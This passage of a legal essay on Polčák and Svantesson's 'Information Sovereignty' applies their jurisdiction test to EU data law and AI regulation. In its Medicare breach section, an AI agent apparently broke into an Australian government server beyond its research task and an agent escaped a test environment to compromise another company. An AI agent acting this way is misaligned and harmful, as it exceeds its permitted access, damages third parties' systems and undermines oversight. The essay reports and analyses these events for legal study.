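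The Regulation covers providers with a "substantial connection" to a member state, Svantesson's own phrase. In *European Union Claims of Jurisdiction over the Internet*, Svantesson criticised the 2018 proposal because a provider could have such a connection merely by targeting customers in a member state, for example by offering an app in the national app store. His objection also applies to the final text, under which targeting is still sufficient, as is an establishment or a significant number of users.

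He was much happier with how the proposal handled conflicts with the law of countries outside the EU. A court would weigh each country's connection to the case, its interest in obtaining or preventing disclosure, and the consequences for the provider. The final Regulation keeps a similar review, under which storing data in a foreign country does not by itself show that the provider has a substantial connection to that country. The Regulation therefore bases jurisdiction on the provider's presence in the European market, and courts weigh the competing interests when foreign law conflicts with disclosure.

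Svantesson also doubted that other countries could copy the requirement to appoint a representative in the EU. A company may accept one representative for the whole European market, but it is unlikely to appoint others in Afghanistan, Argentina and Australia.

The Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark, as McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* notes. The companion directive requires providers to name someone to receive the orders, but many member states have been late in putting it into national law. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* named 22 that had not reported doing so in full. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other states on the day the Regulation began to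 apply. It is too early to know how judges will balance interests under the Regulation.

### Data transfers and global delisting

Chapter 9 is about personal data that crosses borders. EU law generally lets companies send this data to another country only if it will remain adequately protected. In October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which many companies had sent data to the United States. In *Are we Stuck in an Era of Jurisdictional Hyper-Regulation?*, which draws on the book, Svantesson took the judgment as a reminder of how much even fairly similar legal systems can differ.

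Europe also applies its own rules abroad through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Svantesson applied his test to the GDPR in 2018. He accepted that the EU had a legitimate interest, but doubted that every company covered had a substantial connection to the EU, and thought the drafters had paid too little attention to other interests. European regulators had given the example of a Japanese web shop that takes euros and ships several orders a day to the EU. Svantesson wondered whether the shop would fall outside the GDPR if it refused euros, or took only one order a day. Some companies withdrew, including the *Chicago Tribune*, which blocked most European readers from its website.

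His remedy was to divide the GDPR into layers. Rules against abusing people's data would apply to a foreign company with only a modest connection to the EU, while administrative duties, such as appointing a data protection officer, would require a much stronger one. A person's right to see their own data would fall in between. The test is most useful here because the balancing happens in advance and produces rules a company could look up.

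The chapter's sharpest criticism is of "European data colonization through global delisting orders". Since 2014 people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to remove such results from its sites worldwide, and fined it €100,000 in 2016 for refusing. Svantesson compared global removal on the basis of one state's law to killing a mosquito with a nuclear bomb. He distinguishes a court's power over a company from the geographical reach of the orders it may give that company. In June 2017 Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a seller's websites from its search results worldwide, and within months an American judge blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

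In *Google v CNIL*, decided on 24 September 2019, the Court of Justice largely avoided what the book had warned against. It found that EU law covered Google because of its activities in France but did not require worldwide delisting. Google had to remove the delisted results from the versions of its search engine for all the member states and, if necessary, take measures to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through its other versions. The judges noted that many countries have no right to delisting, or balance privacy against the public's access to information differently.

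The location of Google's servers played no part in this. The court had authority because the company was present in France, and the reach of the remedy depended on where people were searching. Territory therefore still limited the order. Svantesson's test can accommodate that limit, since a delisting order that stops at the EU's borders interferes less with other states' interests.

The judgment did not fully refute the charge, because the court added that EU law does not forbid worldwide delisting. A national authority may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court annulled the CNIL's fine in March 2020. Nine days after *Google v CNIL*, the Court of Justice held in an Austrian case against Facebook that EU law on online services allows national courts to order the worldwide removal of defamatory posts, so long as they respect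 international law. The court left national courts to work out what international law permits, which is the question the three-part test was meant to answer.

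## Reviews of the book and its application to AI, 2018 to 2026

### Reception

In his 2018 review, Keele called the book theoretical and specialised, and recommended it mainly to libraries whose readers research jurisdiction or global information policy. He pointed out that Polčák and Svantesson had already published parts of the argument in law journals, and that those articles might be enough for some researchers. But he thought their test could work for subjects the book does not concentrate on, such as intellectual property and international financial transactions.

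Claudia Quelle gave the book a four-page review in the *European Data Protection Law Review* the same year. Edward Elgar Publishing prints endorsements from two specialists. Lee Bygrave of the University of Oslo calls the book a "provocative, well-argued and entertaining critique of jurisdictional dogmas", and Christopher Kuner, editor-in-chief of *International Data Privacy Law*, calls it "learned, imaginative, entertaining, and illuminating". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these are poor evidence of how other scholars received the book.

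### AI sovereignty

Neither Keele nor the two endorsers mentioned AI, and the book has no chapter on it. "AI sovereignty" has since become a policy term for a state's control over the AI systems, data and computing power it depends on, though people use it in several senses.

Governments often associate sovereignty with physical infrastructure. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that India's data centre policy stresses hosting data centres at home to protect national interests, and that the European Commission has called domestic data centres and clouds essential for European sovereignty. Polčák and Svantesson would presumably be sceptical, since they deny any direct link between territory and data.

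Maryna Chekh (2026) argues in *Інформаційний суверенітет у цифрову епоху* ("Information Sovereignty in the Digital Age") that Ukraine, which faces Russian disinformation, should understand sovereignty as a responsibility to protect its citizens' dignity and mental integrity. She wants a human to be able to review the decision when AI systems affect people's rights.

Chekh cites *Information Sovereignty* for the traditional idea that a state has exclusive and absolute power over its territory and population. Polčák and Svantesson describe that idea to criticise it, so she is using their book as a source for the idea without engaging with their argument. Her position has one advantage over theirs, which is that she wants to protect the dignity of citizens and so does not have to explain why a government's dignity should matter as much as a person's.

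*Informational Sovereignty* (Gillibrand and Draper, 2023) uses almost the same phrase as the book but cites neither Polčák nor Svantesson. It is about AI tools for lawyers and courts. In Gillibrand and Draper's view, whether such a tool suits the country that uses it depends on whose work it was trained on, not on where its servers are, though server location does affect whether people can reach and rely on it.

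Gillibrand and Draper use the number 123456789 to show that digits mean little without context. It can be an American's social security number or a company's tax number, depending on where the hyphens go. Polčák draws much the same distinction between data and information. Gillibrand and Draper conclude that local lawyers must supply the context, just as a lawyer who isn't licensed to practise in a country cannot help make its precedents.

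Developers would therefore train a legal model only on data from people in the jurisdiction, which would include everyone who practises in that legal community, wherever they are. Auditors would need to be able to check that the model's outputs reflect what accepted practitioners do, and nobody should be able to alter those outputs as they pass between systems. This rule covers what a tool must have learned before a country relies on it, but it does not help answer the book's question of which of several states may act when the tool causes harm.

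The proposal would be hard to carry out in a small country if its lawyers don't write enough to train a good model. Gillibrand and Draper themselves require a dataset large enough to give predictable results. Local data also might not prevent bias. One of their main examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an automated system was much more likely to flag ethnic minority families as fraudulent. They attribute this to institutional racism in the Dutch tax authority, so a model trained only on data from Dutch officials would probably have had the same bias.

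They find support in the draft EU AI Act, which required data used in high-risk systems to take account of the specific geographical setting where they would be used. But data can meet that requirement without coming from the place itself.

### The reach of the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established. It also covers foreign providers, and foreign organisations that use AI in their work, if someone uses the system's output in the Union. The book predates the Act, so Polčák and Svantesson did not apply their ideas to it themselves, nor did they make the later applications to the Australian breach, export controls and data centres.

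Whether the use of output in the EU shows a substantial connection depends on how the output gets there. Suppose an Irish bank sends job applications to a contractor in Manila, which ranks them with an AI system and returns a shortlist. The system never enters the EU, but applicants in Dublin lose interviews because of it. The contractor knows who its client is and whom its rankings affect, so the connection is substantial. The EU has a legitimate interest in fair hiring, and the Philippines has little reason to object. The rule therefore passes the test in this case, and it stops the bank from avoiding the Act by sending the work abroad.

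Suppose a consultancy in Mumbai uses AI to write a report for an Indian client, and the client forwards it to its Paris office. The client has used the output in the Union, but the consultancy neither planned this nor knew about it, so the connection is hardly substantial. The Act's preamble limits the rule to output intended for use in the Union, but Article 2 itself does not mention intention. The rule will pass the substantial connection test much more often if courts follow the preamble.

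Svantesson had a similar worry about the GDPR and the Japanese web shop, and his remedy would work here too. The Act already adjusts a company's duties to the risk its system poses, and it could also adjust them to the company's connection with the EU. The bans on the worst practices would then apply even to companies with a slight connection, while the paperwork would apply only to those with a strong one.

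Article 2 takes some account of other states' interests. For example, it exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under police or judicial cooperation agreements with the EU, provided they adequately protect people's rights. Its application also doesn't depend on where the server is located, in line with the book's approach.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures on Australian health spending and drug subsidies. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

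Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts the events using documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to send commands to the Medicare server through the public page without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

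OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but did not tell Australia until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, where staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That early report dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents date it to June.

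Australia's claim easily passes the test. The agent entered a government system, which is a substantial connection wherever the server was, and Australia has a legitimate interest in the security of its services. Whether the claim is reasonable depends on what Australia wants to do.

Australia could certainly investigate. Its officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, so they needed evidence that the company held. An order for OpenAI's records of this breach would be reasonable even if the records were in California. Australia's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States would be little help, because such agreements do not let the foreign government target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. This shows why Svantesson wanted to treat investigation separately, since Australia needs the evidence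 whether or not it later prosecutes anyone.

Australia also plans new standards, which Albanese said would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). This is a common way to regulate foreign companies, but it is poorly suited to the breach, because the agent was not a product that OpenAI sold to Australians, and a company with no Australian customers could have caused the same harm. Under the three-part test, the harm itself would provide the connection to Australia.

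An Australian order to shut the model down everywhere would be much harder to defend. Like a worldwide delisting order, it would impose one country's decision on users and governments everywhere else. An order to keep OpenAI's agents out of Australian government systems would deal with most of the danger and place far less of a burden on others.

The United States also has a strong claim, since OpenAI is an American company and the country has an interest in how its companies behave and in its relations with an ally. Only American authorities can search the company's offices in San Francisco. If OpenAI had rented the agent's servers in Norway, Norway would have a claim too, but a weaker one, much like Thailand's in Keele's bank example.

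As in Keele's example, the older grounds give the same main claimants, since Australia can cite effects on its territory and the United States can cite territory and nationality. The test again does not settle which state should go first, though that has caused little trouble so far. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties in Australia over the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

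Under due diligence, the question is instead whether the United States should have prevented the breach. The *Corfu Channel* rule covers only what a state knowingly allows, and nothing suggests that the American government knew about this agent in June. On 21 July, as Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* notes, OpenAI publicly reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. From then on, the American government could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. But this warning came a month after the Medicare breach and was far less specific than a list of compromised computers in Thailand.

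OpenAI is easier to fault, because it waited about four weeks between recording the breach and reporting it. Australia is now considering a similar duty for companies. Albanese's department, PM&C, led a review of the incident, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* included the question of whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a company's AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as Bot Mutiny quotes it.

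This closely resembles due diligence, except that a national court enforces the duty and a company owes it, much as Czech cybersecurity law places its duties on providers. Under the offence, prosecutors might also not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in. The offence's weakness is enforcement, because Australia can fine a company that has money or staff there but would need help from the home states of other companies.

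### Export controls on AI models

The EU's rule concerns where people use a model's output, whereas an export control can restrict where the model itself goes. For example, a hypothetical Chinese rule could restrict deploying certain AI models overseas but not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which let one company's software use another's.

Suppose a hospital in Jakarta used one of the restricted models. The rule would apply if the developer installed the model on servers in Jakarta, but not if the model ran in Shanghai and the doctors sent it questions over the internet. The doctors would get the same answers either way. Polčák would say that the information is the same in both cases because it has the same effect on the doctors. The rule would instead treat the model as an object and apply only if it crossed the border.

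A government could have a sensible reason for this. While the model runs in Shanghai, the developer can refuse a customer, change the model or switch it off. Once a foreign company has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can copy them and ignore the developer's later instructions. Controlling the object therefore helps keep control over the process. Polčák made a similar exception for devices and encryption keys.

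Also exempting models that anyone can already download would fit his point about copying. But the exemption for remote access would leave a gap, because foreign developers could learn a good deal from a model that never left Shanghai by training their own models on its answers.

If the hospital were in Lyon, the Chinese rule would not apply to the same service, but the EU's AI Act still could. The rules would not conflict, because China would only be declining to restrict a service that the EU regulates.

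### Data centres and the case for territory

One could object that AI has made territory more important. A company can move an email to Dublin in seconds, but large AI models run on thousands of scarce chips, in buildings that take years to plan and need a lot of electricity. The state where such a building stands can inspect it, cut off its power or send in the police. The objection is largely right about enforcement, which was always the most territorial kind of jurisdiction.

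It is less clear that having a data centre gives a country control over it. Richardson and colleagues looked at who operates data centres outside the United States. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries, mainly with the AI search tool Perplexity, and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. Few disclosed their computing power, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of it.

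| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country, except China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Companies from other countries ran most of the remaining projects, but these accounted for almost none of the investment.

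American companies therefore operated relatively few projects but many of the most expensive ones. Because some operators are not identified, the American share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them is American, to 84%, if all of them are. The sample may also be skewed, because the researchers asked Perplexity about "sovereign compute projects", a phrase that probably favoured projects with government backing. They warn that Chinese data centres are poorly documented.

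Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing power. They add the 54% on American soil to 48% of the rest. This estimate is less reliable than the first finding because the 54% is a share of capacity from a report on hyperscale data centres, the very large ones run by big cloud companies, and may not hold for computing power in general.

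Even on the lowest figure, a government that builds data centres to protect its sovereignty may find that a foreign state can reach them through the operator. This is good evidence for Polčák and Svantesson's complaint about single-factor tests. It is weaker evidence that lawyers need a new test, because the American claim rests on nationality, which the Harvard Draft already listed second in 1935. The researchers also say that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements, so a legal claim alone does not establish it.

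The three-part test would be more useful when the host state and the operator's home state disagree. For example, the United States might order an American operator in Norway to cut off a customer it suspects of using AI to design a weapon, and Norway might object. Norway could stop the work by sending police to close the building, and the United States could stop it through the operator, which runs the software, but neither could easily keep it going alone. The American order would be reasonable if the evidence were strong and Norway had refused to look at it. It would be much less reasonable if Norway were already investigating, or if the order covered every customer in the building.
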